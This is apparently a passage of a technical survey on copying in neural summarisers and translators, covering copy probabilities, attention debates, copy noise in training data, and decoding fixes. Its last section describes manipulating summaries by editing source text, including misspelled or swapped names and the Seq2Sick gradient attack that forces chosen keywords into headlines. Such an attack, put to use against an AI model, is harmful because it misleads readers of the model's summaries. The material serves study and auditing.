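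penalty = t × 0.5 × max(0, 0.4 − average p_gen)

Because t is the length of the candidate so far, the penalty starts small and does not eliminate candidates too early. A ten-word candidate with an average p_gen of 0.3 loses 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 from its score, the logarithm of its probability.

On a sample of 500 articles, with coverage, the average p_gen rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The share of 25-word sequences copied straight from the article changed far more, dropping from 28.72% to 3.93% on the full test set, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 36.22. A single generated word in the middle of a copied passage can break up many 25-word sequences but hardly changes the average. Weber and colleagues suggest that such a word also lets the attention move to another part of the article. The average p_gen is therefore a poor measure of how much of a summary is verbatim.

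One of their examples also shows that the gentler method can introduce factual errors. According to the article, a judge has ordered the US defence department to release photos of detainee abuse, but the photos won't be made public right away. In the new summary, the photos "may have been made public right away". Weber and colleagues present this summary as an example of better condensing and do not comment on the reversal.

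### The posterior copy probability

In *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2019) use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given evidence, to work out where a particular word came from. The calculation combines p_gen with both distributions.

Imagine that the network tosses a weighted coin at each step. With probability p_gen, it draws a word from the generation distribution, and otherwise it draws one from the copy distribution. The two terms that make up P(w) are then the chance of generating the word w, p_gen × P_vocab(w), and the chance of copying it, (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w), where P_copy(w) is the total attention on w. Once w has appeared in the summary, the probability that the network copied it is:

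(1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w) / P(w)

This is the posterior copy probability. Before anyone knows the word, the probability of copying is just 1 − p_gen. Two invented cases show how far the word itself can shift it:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| p_gen | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P_vocab(w) | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| P_copy(w) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| From generation | 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| From copying | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
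| P(w) | 0.1208 | 0.22 |
| Posterior copy probability | 0.99 | 0.18 |

In the first case, p_gen indicates generation, but the network almost certainly copied the word. This could happen with a rare surname that is in the vocabulary but that the generator gave a low probability. In the second case, p_gen indicates copying, but the word probably came from the generator. This might happen with the "of" in a familiar phrase.

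Writing the result as odds makes it easier to see why this happens. The odds of copying against generation are (1 − p_gen)/p_gen multiplied by P_copy(w)/P_vocab(w). In the first case this is 0.25 × 600, or 150 to 1. A p_gen between 0.1 and 0.9 can change the odds by a factor of nine at most in either direction, but one distribution can give a word hundreds of times more probability than the other. For most rare words, the second ratio therefore determines whether copying or generation is more likely.

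p_gen is still accurate on average across the words the network might output. If the network drew many words at random from P(w) at the same step, their posterior copy probabilities would average 1 − p_gen. But p_gen can be badly off for the word the network does output. Beam search complicates this further because it looks for probable sequences instead of drawing words at random.

Shen and colleagues average the posterior over all the words of the test summaries and call the result the pointing ratio. They use it to study a modified network that can edit the word it points to, for example by changing "girl" to "child". The network's ratio was above 60% on CNN/Daily Mail and Gigaword (a collection of news headlines), and below 40% on XSum. A high posterior in such a network means only that the summary word derives from a source word, which may have a different form or meaning. In one case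 the network changed "death row" to "deaths row". An audit of an editing network therefore has to record both the source word and the word that appears in the summary.

The coin toss is also only a way of dividing up the probability, because a network with a soft switch adds the copying and generation terms together without selecting one. A posterior of 0.99 means that copying supplied 99% of the word's probability.

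### Which occurrence it copied

The posterior can also be split by source position. For a copied word, each occurrence in the source gets a share in proportion to its attention weight. Shen and colleagues extend this to generated words by assuming the attention weights show which source words the generator used. They combine the shares for copying and generation, weighted by the probability of each.

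Take "germany" in the worked example of the pointer-generator, where copying supplied seven-eighths of the word's probability. If beam search keeps "germany" as the next word, its posterior copy probability is therefore 0.875, and the weights change as follows:

| Position in the source | Attention | After the output word is known |
|---|---|---|
| "2-0" | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| First "germany" | 0.2 | 0.61 |
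| Second "germany" | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Attention alone would wrongly trace the word "germany" to the score. To measure how much the correction helps in practice, Shen and colleagues marked by hand which source words correspond to the words of 100 human-written summaries. In a standard pointer-generator, the strongest attention weight matched their marking for 43.5% of the words, and the posterior matched for 51.2%. In the network that edits words, the figures were 53.3% for attention and 62.8% for the posterior.

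The correction clearly helps, but even the better figure for the standard network is only about half. Many words in human summaries have no exact match in the source, so the figure might be higher for a network's own summaries, which copy more. Even so, readers should check the strongest position before treating it as a citation.

Repeated words make it harder to tell how much a copied word depends on untrusted text. Suppose a page contains a news report followed by readers' comments, and a politician's name appears in both. If the name has an attention weight of 0.35 in the report and 0.3 in a comment, the network may be adding the two. An auditor needs to see the separate weights, because the total of 0.65 makes the copying look certain but hides that almost half the support comes from a comment that anyone could have written.

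### Generated words still depend on the source

The generator also uses the source, through the context vector, so a word with a posterior copy probability of zero can still depend entirely on the article. The posterior therefore does not measure how much the source influenced a word.

When Wilber and colleagues turned copying off completely, the topic and a few details of the article still reached the summary through the generator. The network wrote about the Premier League when the article was about a Liverpool player. For an article about a speed camera that had been out of action for more than two years, it wrote a garbled sentence about "the past two years".

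Shen and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a network that never had a copy mechanism. They split rare words into smaller pieces, so that no word was out of vocabulary, and trained networks with and without a copy mechanism on CNN/Daily Mail. Only 0.38% of the words written by the network without the mechanism were absent from the article, compared with 0.04% for the pointer-generator and 9.08% for human summaries. The ROUGE-1 scores were 39.79 without the mechanism and 40.03 with it. They conclude that once out-of-vocabulary words are no longer a problem, an ordinary network with attention can learn most copying by itself.

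This limits the use of a copy log as a defence. If an operator distrusts one paragraph of a page and blocks any word the network copied from it, the paragraph can still affect the generated words, p_gen and the attention on other paragraphs. The reliable way to remove its influence is to remove it from the input. Running the network with and without the paragraph also measures its effect directly, which the posterior can't do.

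### Copied words in a false sentence

Even a perfect record of where each word came from would not show whether the sentence is faithful. In the first example in the paper by See and colleagues, the article says that President Buhari plans to aggressively fight corruption that has long plagued Nigeria. Its next sentence says that he will give rapid attention to curbing violence in the north-east, where the armed group Boko Haram operates. The pointer-generator without coverage wrote that he plans to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria".

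See and colleagues describe this summary as accurate but repetitive, and they do not object to its claim about corruption. Every word of that claim is in the article, and the network could have copied each one with a posterior close to 1, but the claim is false because the article places the violence in the north-east and describes corruption as a problem of the whole country. With coverage, the network completed the sentence as the article does.

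Shen and colleagues trained a pointer-generator that made a worse mistake of the same kind. The source text describes a woman who said the British queen's representative in Australia had raped her, and whose surviving relatives want to withdraw a lawsuit against him. The summary describes them as the "surviving relatives of british queen's representative". Shen and colleagues note that the network went wrong when it entered generation mode at "of british", which fits the earlier finding that p_gen rises at joins.

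A correct detail can also make an invented claim more convincing. One XSum article is about the memoir of the actress Tippi Hedren, who is 86. When Wilber and colleagues added coverage to their XSum network, it generated the claim that an "actress hitchcock" had "died at the age of 86". The death is invented, but the age and the name both come from the article, in which Hedren accuses the director Hitchcock of harassment.

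### Whether attention explains the output

Copy logs rely on attention weights, and researchers disagree about whether such weights explain what a network does. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they generally do not, after studying networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explained an output, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

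Jain and Wallace found that, in networks like the encoder of the pointer-generator, a word's attention weight correlated only weakly with how much the output changed when the word was left out. They could also often change the weights drastically without affecting the result. In one negative film review, the network gave the word "waste" a high attention weight. When they constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, which means clearly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

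Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Training adjusts the attention together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted from outside are not ones the network would have computed. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one. As part of their evidence, they gave a trained network's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. Its score for detecting diabetes in hospital records was 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights and 0.503 for weights trained to be misleading. For detecting a type of anaemia, however, the misleading weights worked as well as the real ones.

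Neither side tested summarisation. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) came closer by testing translation. For each translated word, it searched for alternative attention weights that lead to the same word, for example by removing the largest weight. It tried only a few kinds of alternative and may have missed others, so its counts likely overstate how reliable attention is.

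Much of the dispute does not apply to a copy mechanism, because its attention weights are part of the output probability. Suppose that p_gen is 0.2, the name "buhari" has an attention weight of 0.6, and the name of his defeated rival, "jonathan", has 0.1. Copying gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.08. Swapping the two weights also swaps these probabilities. The film classifier, by contrast, uses its weights only to blend vectors. Each vector already contains information about the surrounding words, so many blends can give the same score.

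Jain and Wallace's argument still applies to copying in one case, when attention moves between two occurrences of the same word, because the copying probability stays the same while the explanation changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that something like this happened in the question-answering tests, where the alternative weights in the published examples favoured another occurrence of the correct word. Jain and Wallace's objections apply in full to generated words, since the generator uses the weights only to blend vectors. Someone reading a log can therefore treat attention as part of the calculation for copied words, but only as a clue for generated ones. The weights do not explain in either case why the network attended to that place.

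### What a usable log would record

Wilber and colleagues saved everything needed to calculate the posterior copy probability, although they mainly analysed p_gen. Saving both distributions in full takes about 50,000 numbers for every output word. An auditor can save far fewer, because the only parts of these distributions used in the calculation are the generator's probability for the chosen word and the attention weights on the 400 or so source tokens.

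| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact source text after any cut-off, with the origin of each passage | Shows what the network could copy and who wrote it |
| For each output word, p_gen and P_vocab(w) | Needed for the posterior copy probability |
| The attention weight on every source position | Separates occurrences of the same word and gives clues about generated words |
| The posterior copy probability, in total and by position | Shows how much of the word's probability came from copying, and from where |
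| The original word, if the network can edit | Shows what the network changed |
| The search settings and any change to p_gen | Makes it possible to reproduce the summary |

The log should also mark every place where consecutive words of the summary come from different parts of the source, and every full stop that cuts a source sentence short. It should show the complete source sentences next to each marked summary sentence. In the Buhari summary, a reader could then see the source sentences about corruption and about violence in the north-east together, and see that the network had joined them.

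## Copying in machine translation and copied sentences in its training data

A German translation of an English news report copies most names, many numbers and the words the two languages share. In *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, Knowles and Koehn (2018) looked for words of at least three characters that occur equally often in a sentence and its translation. These made up 7.6% to 9.2% of the tokens in their German and English training data, and 1.8% to 3.3% in its cleaner parts. On the English side, names were the largest group, followed by numbers and ordinary nouns.

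Translation systems need to copy, but far less than summarisers do. A wrongly copied word is easier to spot in a translation because it is usually in the wrong language. Translation therefore shows how copying fails, even in networks that have no copy mechanism.

### Numbered placeholders

Neubig's method of replacing a placeholder with the most attended source word requires attention weights. In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) used an English–French network without attention, so they trained it to output placeholders that identify a source word. They first ran a program over the training data to find which words in each sentence pair correspond.

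In the simplest scheme, the placeholders are numbered. One English sentence begins "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis". Both "ecotax" and "Pont-de-Buis" are out of vocabulary, so they become unknown words 1 and 2. The French training sentence uses the same numbers for "écotaxe" and "Pont-de-Buis". When the trained network outputs a numbered placeholder, a separate program looks up the source word with that number in a dictionary. It inserts the translation if there is one and otherwise copies the source word unchanged.

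This scheme can't handle "portique", the French for "portico". The network's vocabulary had 200,000 English words but only 40,000 or 80,000 French ones. "Portique" was missing from it, but "portico" was included and so had no number. Luong and colleagues therefore tried placeholders that give the distance between the positions of the French word and its English counterpart, up to seven places in either direction. These can point to any source word within that range, whether or not it is in the vocabulary.

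In a direct comparison, matching the unknown words in order raised the BLEU score by 0.8 points, numbered placeholders raised it by 1.0, and distances raised it by more than 2. Across the larger systems, distances added 2.3 to 2.8 points with the 40,000-word vocabulary and 1.6 to 1.9 with the 80,000-word one. The gain was 4.8 points for the 500 test sentences with the most rare words.

A distance is easier to audit than p_gen because it identifies a single source position, but that position can be wrong. In one example, the English source sentence said that Renamo, a party in Mozambique, "was abandoning the 1992 peace accord". The network's placeholder for the French verb pointed to "was" instead of "abandoning", one word too early. The dictionary therefore supplied "était", and the French translation said that Renamo was the 1992 peace accord.

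### The pointer softmax

*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) added pointing to a network with attention. Its pointer softmax has a switch, a generation distribution over the vocabulary, and a copy distribution over source positions that reuses the attention weights. It keeps every vocabulary word and every source position as a separate candidate and picks the most probable, whereas the pointer-generator network of the following year adds the two distributions together.

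The worked example of the pointer-generator shows the difference. The weight on generation there was 0.3, and "germany" occurred twice in the source with attention weights of 0.2 and 0.1. With the same numbers, the main candidates in a pointer softmax are:

| Candidate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Copy "2-0" | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Copy the first "germany" | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Generate "beat" | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
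| Copy the second "germany" | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Generate "germany" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

The pointer-generator gives "germany" the sum of its three entries, 0.24, while its best candidate in the pointer softmax has only 0.14. If "beat" had a probability of 0.2, it would rank above "germany" in the pointer softmax but not in the pointer-generator. But the pointer softmax gives every output word one definite origin, so an auditor can tell from the chosen candidate whether the network copied the word and from which position, without calculating a posterior copy probability.

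How informative that position is depends on the training labels. When a French word was missing from the vocabulary, Gulcehre and colleagues labelled the position of the same word in the English sentence. If the English sentence didn't contain it, they looked for an English word that a dictionary gives as its translation. If that failed too, they used the position with the highest attention weight. This last kind of label is just the position the network was already attending to most, so the network can't learn from it which English word corresponds to the missing French word.

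Pointing raised the BLEU score for English–French translation from 20.19 to 23.76. The gain was much smaller for summarisation, where the networks generated headlines for news items from Gigaword. On 2,000 test items, ROUGE-1 rose from 34.87 to 35.19 and ROUGE-2 from 16.54 to 16.66, differences that could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the headline network rarely needed to point. Its vocabulary had 75,000 words, compared with 30,000 for translation, and its training data had only 2.7 pointers per 100 examples. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried pointing to names, which raised the number to 161 per 100, but ROUGE-1 then improved by only 0.22. They suspect the improvement was small because they had replaced the names with numbers that recur in every document, so the names were no longer rare.

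### Contexts that trigger copying

Most later translation systems split rare words into shorter pieces, as Shen and colleagues did, which lets the systems copy a name without a pointer. To find out when such a network copies, Knowles and Koehn took sentences from the training data, replaced one word in each and translated the results.

One of the sentences was "Therefore, Mrs Ashton, your role in this is invaluable". When "June" replaced "Ashton", the German translation contained "Frau June", although "June" was copied in only 0.8% of its occurrences in the training data. The network also copied the name "Lutreo", which did not occur in its training data. In that data, 84.8% of the names after a comma and "Mrs" were the same in both languages, compared with 15.3% of those after "Republic of". The more often words were copied in a given context in the training data, the more often the network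 copied words there that it normally translated.

Copying "June" is sensible here, because after "Mrs" it is probably a name and not a month. But the network also copied words after the stock phrases "stay at" and "rates for", which often preceded the name of a hotel in the training data, even when those words were ordinary ones that it should have translated.

Capitalisation also affects copying. The network copied unfamiliar names 40.2% of the time in lower case, 81.7% in their normal spelling and 94.4% in capitals. Part of the difference arises because words in capitals break into more pieces, but the effect remained when Knowles and Koehn compared words with the same number of pieces. An attacker who writes the source text controls both the context and the capitals, and could use them to influence copying when the system is in use.

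When the network failed to copy a name, it often altered the spelling, for example from "Bishnu" to "Bischnu". Sometimes it substituted a more common name of the same kind, such as Dublin for the German city of Halle. If a sentence contained "in the", an unusual name and "States", the translation sometimes referred to the United States regardless of the name. A reader who sees only the translation will notice a word left in English but can't detect such a substitution.

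### Copies that nobody intended

Developers collect much of their training data for translation from the web, where many sites are only partly translated. A program that pairs the English and German versions of a page may find the same English sentence in both. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, checked by hand 200 sentence pairs from one such collection. Only 23% were usable, while 4% had identical text on both sides and another 20% had both sentences in the same language.

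Copy noise refers to training pairs whose target is the untranslated source sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) noticed the problem when they plotted the probability of sampled translations against their quality. For one English sentence, a cluster of samples had a very high probability but a very low BLEU score. In these samples, the network had copied the English sentence almost word for word.

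*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* reports that 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs in two standard collections, English–German and English–French, were copies. The paper counts a target sentence as a copy if the words it shares with the source make up at least half of all the distinct words in the two sentences. Two sentences with six distinct words each meet this threshold if they share four, because together they contain eight distinct words.

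The English–French network copied more than that. With a beam size of 1, which keeps only the best partial translation, 2.6% of its outputs were copies. The share rose as the search widened, to 2.9% with a beam size of 5 and 3.5% with 20. The network had attention but no copy mechanism, so there was no copy switch to record.

To confirm the cause, Ott and colleagues took an English–German collection without copies and replaced a random share of the German sentences with their English sources. With a beam size of 20, copies in just 1% of the pairs lowered the score by up to 3.3 BLEU points. With copies in 10% of the pairs, the score fell by more than half for every beam size except 1.

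### How a rare copy becomes the most probable output

Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, uses a simple calculation to explain why a small number of copies does so much damage. Suppose that 1% of the training targets are copies and a network has learned this proportion exactly. For any source sentence, it gives the copy a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 among the correct translations. If there are 100 equally probable translations, each gets 0.0099, which is already less than the copy's probability.

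A sentence can easily have more than a hundred translations. Seven independent choices between two equally good wordings give 2⁷ = 128 translations, each with a probability of about 0.0077. Ten such choices give 1,024 translations, each with a probability of about 0.001, and the copy is then ten times as probable as any of them. If the wordings are not equally good, the best translation has a larger share of the probability, and the sentence needs more choices before the copy becomes more probable than that translation.

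Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, compare this kind of problem to vote splitting in an election, where many similar candidates divide the majority's votes and an outsider with a small but undivided following wins. The copy is like that outsider because there is only one way to reproduce the source exactly.

Beam search doesn't always find the most probable sentence, which helps when the training data contains copied sentences. Ott and colleagues measured the probability of copying the source at each position. The first source word had a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in the training data, but after three copied words the network was almost certain to continue copying. Beam search can therefore discard a copy in the first few steps, before the probability of continuing it rises.

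An invented example with 10% copies shows how beam size determines whether the output is a translation or a copy. Every correct translation has ten words, with two equally good choices for each word. The copy also has ten words, but after the first, the network gives each remaining word a probability of 1.

| Words written | Number of partial translations | Probability of each | Probability of the copy |
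|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1125 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.056 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0009 | 0.1 |

A search with a beam size of 5 drops the copy at the third word, because eight partial translations are more probable, and it ends with a correct translation. A beam size of 10 has room for all eight and the copy, which ranks first from the fourth word to the end. In real sentences, the choices at each word are not equally probable, so some of the partial translations are improbable and the copy can stay in a smaller beam.

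The network in this example has learned its training data perfectly, and the wider search finds more probable translations than the narrow one. Ott and colleagues point out that the drop in quality does not have to mean that the network or the search has failed. They also drew random translations from their noisy networks instead of searching for the most probable one. Counting partial copies, these samples contained about as much copying as the training data, so the excess copies come largely from searching for the most probable sentence.

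### Which side of the pair holds the copy

Khayrallah and Koehn tested copy noise in a German–English system. They added copied pairs to a clean collection, in amounts from 5% to 100% of its size, and compared the result with an older statistical system that assembles translations from a table of phrases. They also reversed the noise by copying the English sentence to the German side. The BLEU scores were:

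| Added pairs, relative to the clean data | None | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, German on both sides | 27.2 | 17.6 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Neural, English on both sides | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Statistical, German on both sides | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 23.8 | 23.4 | 21.1 |

With 10% German copies in the training data, 57% of the neural system's outputs needed fewer edits to match the German source than to match the reference translation. With 20%, 60% of the outputs were identical to the source. The statistical system never copied more than one test sentence exactly.

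Khayrallah and Koehn suggest that the neural network overfits the copied pairs, learning them too closely at the expense of the others. Its score on held-out sentences did improve at first and then fall as training continued. But a collapse would be likely even without overfitting. Adding copied pairs equal to 10% of the clean data makes about 9% of all pairs copies. If a sentence has more than ten equally good translations, a copy is then more probable than any one of them.

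In a system that translates German into English, English copies in the training data are almost harmless. They train the network to output English when given English, which it rarely receives in use. German copies are harmful because they train it to output German when given German, which is the input it receives in use and should translate into English.

Some developers add copies on purpose, using text in the target language, which is easy to find in large amounts without a translation. According to Khayrallah and Koehn, Currey and colleagues added such copies together with machine-translated text in a 2017 experiment. Translation improved between English and Romanian and between English and Turkish, and neither improved nor got worse between English and German.

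In *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, Burlot and Yvon (2019) tried several versions of this method for translation from English. They copied French or German sentences from the European Parliament to the English side. In one version they marked every copied word with its language, so that the network could not confuse the French "résumé" with an English word, for instance. In another they also deleted some of the marked words and shuffled the rest slightly. The BLEU scores on parliamentary text were:

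| Added training data | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25 | 21.36 |
| Plain copies | 31.65 | 22.15 |
| Marked copies | 32.01 | 22.58 |
| Marked copies with deletions and shuffling | 31.87 | 22.92 |
| Sources translated back by a neural system | 33.30 | 23.00 |

The gains are small, and not all of them come from copying. The original training data contained no parliamentary debates, so any text from the Parliament would help the network learn useful vocabulary and phrasing. On news text, marked copies lowered the French score from 33.06 to 32.33 and barely changed the German score.

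Burlot and Yvon also gave the French network unseen French sentences to copy. Its average loss was 0.33, compared with 58.52 when translating from English, so it had learned to copy almost perfectly, but it still translated English input. A network can be very good at copying without copying at the wrong time if it is clear from the training data which inputs to copy. Copied sentences in the training data help or do little harm when the output is in the right language and the input differs from what the system will have to translate.

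### Filtering and voting

To remove copied sentences from the training data, Ott and colleagues scored every training pair with a network trained on clean data and discarded low-scoring pairs. They also filtered out finished translations that overlapped with their source by half or more during the search. Each method greatly reduced the damage from wide beams, and together they raised the best BLEU score by 0.5 points over a network trained on all the data.

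Such filters can also remove correct text. Khayrallah and Koehn mention lists of country names, many of which are spelled the same in both languages. The overlap filter would be of little use for summaries. A summary made entirely of copied sentences would usually pass, because a long article contains so many other words that the overlap stays well below half. Copying a sentence may also be what the summariser should do.

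Minimum Bayes risk decoding changes how the system chooses an output without changing the network. The system samples a set of translations from the network, compares each with all the others and picks the one with the highest average similarity. A copy of the source sentence can be the most probable output and still not be picked, because it resembles few of the other samples.

Suppose 100 samples consist of 10 identical copies and 90 different translations. Let the similarity be 1 for identical sentences, 0.6 for two different translations, and 0.1 for a copy and a translation. The average similarity for a copy is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.19. For a translation, including its similarity of 1 with itself, it is (1 + 89 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.55. The system therefore chooses a translation, although the copy is ten times as common as any single translation. With these values, it would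 choose a copy only if more than 36 of the 100 samples were copies.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding on models trained with different amounts of copy noise. They drew 100 samples for each sentence and compared the results with beam search, using a beam size of 5. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, around 50% of beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of MBR outputs. When copies made up 5% to 25% of the training pairs, MBR decoding scored far higher than beam search, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German. With very few copies, the two methods performed about equally well.

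Müller and Sennrich call this setting artificial because developers can easily remove copies from their data. On text like the network's training data, minimum Bayes risk decoding did not outperform beam search, and drawing and comparing 100 samples takes much more computation. It did better on two of four unfamiliar kinds of text, where it also produced fewer translations unrelated to the source. The experiment is most valuable as evidence about the cause of the copying, since the same network copied far less when only the method of choosing its output changed.

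The method works against errors that are rare among the samples. If a source contains a false claim, nearly all the samples will repeat it, so choosing the most typical sample will preserve the claim.

### Copying inherited from pre-training

Pre-training can also leave a network with a tendency to copy. Many developers use this stage to train a network on large amounts of ordinary text before they train it to translate. In one common pre-training task, the network receives a sentence with some words missing and has to reproduce the full sentence. It copies about 65% of the tokens in this task, whereas translation requires it to copy fewer than 10%.

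*On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared an English–German network trained from scratch with one that started from a pre-trained model. After 100 steps of translation training, the pre-trained network copied 89% of its words and the other copied none. The gap then narrowed, but the pre-trained network still copied more at the end. In one sentence, it left "Marshal" in English in the title of the Egyptian field marshal Hussein Tantawi, while the other network translated it correctly.

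Liu and colleagues also tested a copying penalty. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every word that occurs in the source by a fixed factor, here 0.7, and leaves punctuation alone. If the source word "Marshal" has a probability of 0.5 and a German alternative has 0.4, the penalty reduces "Marshal" to 0.35 and the German word wins. At 0.9 against 0.05, "Marshal" would still win with 0.63. The results for 3,003 test sentences were:

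| | Human translation | From scratch | Pre-trained | Pre-trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | – | 28.3 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Share of words copied | 8.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Share of copied words absent from the human translation | – | 17.4% | 27.6% | 16.8% |
| Sentences overlapping with the source by more than half | 9 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The pre-trained network wrongly copied about 3.0% of its words (the second row multiplied by the third), compared with 1.6% for the network trained from scratch. Both correctly copied between 7.7% and 7.8%. Nearly all the additional copying was therefore wrong when judged against a single human translation, which may not include every acceptable choice. Most of the increase was in names.

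The pre-trained network still translated better overall. Its remaining errors were mostly single words, and only 50 of its 3,003 outputs nearly copied a whole sentence. These figures date from 2021 and cover one language pair, so they are a poor guide to how often the large language models now used for translation leave text untranslated.

The best penalty also depends on the text. When Liu and colleagues trained a German–English system on medical documents and tested it on texts about software, a factor of 1.2, which encourages copying, worked best. It raised the BLEU score from 29.8 to 31.5 because such texts contain many terms that should stay unchanged. A factor of 0.7, which worked best for news, would probably make the system translate some of those terms.

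## Altering words in the source to change the summary

In Knowles and Koehn's translation experiments, the words around a name affected whether the network copied it. An article's writer can similarly influence a copying summariser through word choice. In the pointer-generator network, this influence comes from the formula for a word's probability, which adds the word's generation probability, weighted by p_gen, to the total attention on that word in the source, weighted by 1 − p_gen.

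### What the author of the source controls

These points are deductions from the formula, not experimental results. The network can output an out-of-vocabulary word only by copying it, so whoever writes the source decides which of these words the summary can contain. *Query-Based Abstractive Summarization Using Neural Networks* (2017) describes copying as using the input text as a secondary output vocabulary. Without a copy mechanism, the generator would output a placeholder for an unknown word, so nobody could use the source to put an unfamiliar string into the summary.

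Suppose the next word should be the name "sterling", with a p_gen of 0.2, a generation probability of 0.3 and an attention weight of 0.6. Its total probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54. The author then misspells the name in the source as "sterlimg", which is out of vocabulary. If the other values stay the same, the misspelling has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the correct name only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the network copies the misspelling.

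The other values would usually change too, because the attention and p_gen both depend on the vectors of the source words. An author without access to the network can't easily predict which way they will shift, but can try several versions of the text and compare the summaries.

Some networks represent every out-of-vocabulary word by the same vector. If an author replaces one out-of-vocabulary surname with another throughout a report, such a network computes the same attention, p_gen and generation distribution as before, and only the copied string changes. If the report is about fraud, the probability of a summary accusing the second person is therefore exactly the same as it was for the first.

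The effect of an edit also depends on the type of switch. The network in *Query-Based Abstractive Summarization Using Neural Networks* has a hard switch. When the switch's value is above 0.5, the network copies the source word with the most attention, so an edit that moves the value from 0.49 to 0.51 can replace a generated word with a copied one. In the pointer-generator, the same shift would change each word's probability by at most 0.02, which affects the choice only if the top two words are nearly tied.

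### Changing a few words to force a new headline

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, searched for small changes to the source that would greatly change the output. Their summariser was an LSTM with attention that generated headlines for news sentences. It chose every word from a fixed vocabulary and had no copy mechanism, so the results don't show how a pointer-generator would respond.

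The attack treats each source word as a vector and looks for changes to these vectors that minimise the sum of three quantities:

- a loss that is high as long as the attack has not achieved its goal
- the total size of the changes, in a form that leaves most words untouched
- the distance from each changed vector to the nearest vector of a real word

It also requires every changed vector to match a real word, because a vector between two words can't appear in a text. When Cheng and colleagues ignored this requirement during the search and picked the nearest words afterwards, all 100 attempts to force chosen keywords into a headline failed. The search uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes to its input affect its output, so the attacker needs access to the network itself.

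The attack aimed to produce either a headline that shared no words with the original or one that contained one, two or three randomly chosen keywords. The tests used 1,000 texts from the Gigaword collection, 624 from DUC2003 and 500 from DUC2004, with average lengths of 30 to 36 words. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of changed words in brackets.

| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
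|---|---|---|---|
| No shared words | 86.0% (2.2) | 85.2% (2.9) | 84.2% (2.5) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.0) | 99.6% (2.3) | 99.6% (2.2) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (5.0) | 87.6% (5.6) | 87.8% (5.1) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.9) | 38.3% (9.4) | 37.4% (9.3) |

The first goal required the new headline to differ from the original at every position, but the same word could appear in both at different positions. The change from "floods on yangtze river continue" to "flooding in water recedes in river" therefore counts as a success, although both contain "river". A changed headline can also still be accurate. In another example, changing one word turned "milosevic orders army back to barracks" into "nato may not attack kosovo". The source said that President Milosevic of Yugoslavia might well avoid an attack by NATO, so the new headline is a fair summary of another part of the sentence.

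The attack inserted "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source to get the keywords "police" and "arrest" into a headline about food shortages in North Korea. The inserted words often occurred with the keywords in the training data, so the network had learned to associate them. The altered sentence begins "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", which any reader would notice. Cheng and colleagues found that only 2.2% of altered sentences differed from the originals in sentiment, but this is a weak test of whether the meaning stayed the same.

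In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) object that a changed output may be the correct response to a changed input. In one of the translation examples from *Seq2Sick*, the attack changed a cooking toddler to a sitting dog, and the German translation described a sitting dog. Henderson and colleagues propose dividing the change in the output's meaning by the change in the input's meaning. This ratio averaged 134.6 for the attacks on headlines, compared with 2.2 for pairs of ordinary texts.

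The attacks therefore did more than trigger correct responses, but the average ratio probably overstates how much more, because a few extreme cases can dominate it. The ratio became very large when the measured change in the input was almost zero, reaching 4,694 in one example.

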